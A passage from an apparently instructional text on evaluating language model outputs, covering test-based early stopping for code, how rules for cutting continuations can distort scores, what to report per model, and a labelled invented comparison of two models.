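3. It runs the function against a set of tests, and ends the output if the function passes them all.

Across 40 combinations of model and benchmark, the number of tokens fell in 35 and stayed the same in 5. Energy use fell in 29, by as much as 65% in Python and 62% in Java. In some of the others, the checks used more energy than the method saved. Accuracy did not fall, because the method ends an output only after a correct solution.

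An evaluator of articles cannot copy this method, since no test can show that an article is finished. Using it for scoring also calls for caution, because a model that fails the tests keeps writing and may pass on a later attempt. The tests then determine both where the output ends and whether it is correct, which favours models that write several versions. Ending each article just before its first factual error would be equivalent, and every model would then score 100%. The rule for where to cut should depend on the format of the text and never on the score.

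### What to report

An evaluator who cuts continuations should choose the rule before seeing any scores and apply it to every model. In the GSM8K case, removing one character from a list of stop strings changed a model's score by 21 points, so someone who tries several rules can probably find one that favours a preferred model. The evaluator can develop the rule on a separate set of continuations, as long as these do not count towards the final result.

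The report should then give the share of outputs that the rule cut for each model separately, because an average across models can hide large differences. In *Beyond Accuracy*, most models rarely hit the length limit, but one model hit it in 85.9% of cases on a set of logic puzzles.

The length of the texts after cutting matters for the same reasons as it did with the biographies. If one model's texts are much shorter than another's, a fair comparison of accuracy might use only the first 100 words of each text.

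Reporting scores with and without the cut shows how much the result depends on the rule. *GVS5H* (2026), a paper on programming with language models, makes this comparison for outputs that reached a limit of 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.6-Terra never reached the limit in 500 runs, but Qwen3.8-27B reached it in 150. Qwen scored 66.8% over all runs and 71.8% over the runs that contained any code. Raising the limit to 250,000 tokens barely helped: 124 runs still reached it, and the score was 70.0%. The score over completed runs probably overstates the model's ability, since harder problems may be more likely to use up the limit.

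Finally, someone who doesn't know which model wrote each text should check a sample of the cuts and a sample of the texts the rule left whole, which may contain quizzes the rule missed.

Here is an invented report on two models, with 200 continuations each:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations cut | 6 (3%) | 60 (30%) |
| Median length before cutting | 410 words | 430 words |
| Median length after cutting | 405 words | 360 words |
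| Correct facts, whole text | 78% | 70% |
| Correct facts, after cutting | 78% | 79% |
| Cuts that a person judged correct | 6 of 6 | 47 of 50 |
| Missed switches among uncut texts | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

Model A is 8 points ahead when the continuations are scored uncut. After the cut, the two are practically level, and Model B's one-point lead may come from its shorter texts. Model A is the better choice for publishing output unedited, because nearly a third of Model B's articles turn into another kind of text. There is no good reason to prefer either model for the accuracy of its prose about rivers.

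The hand check found 47 of 50 cuts correct, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 84% to 98%, so as many as one in six of Model B's cuts could be wrong. If that many errors could change the conclusion, the evaluator should read the other ten as well.
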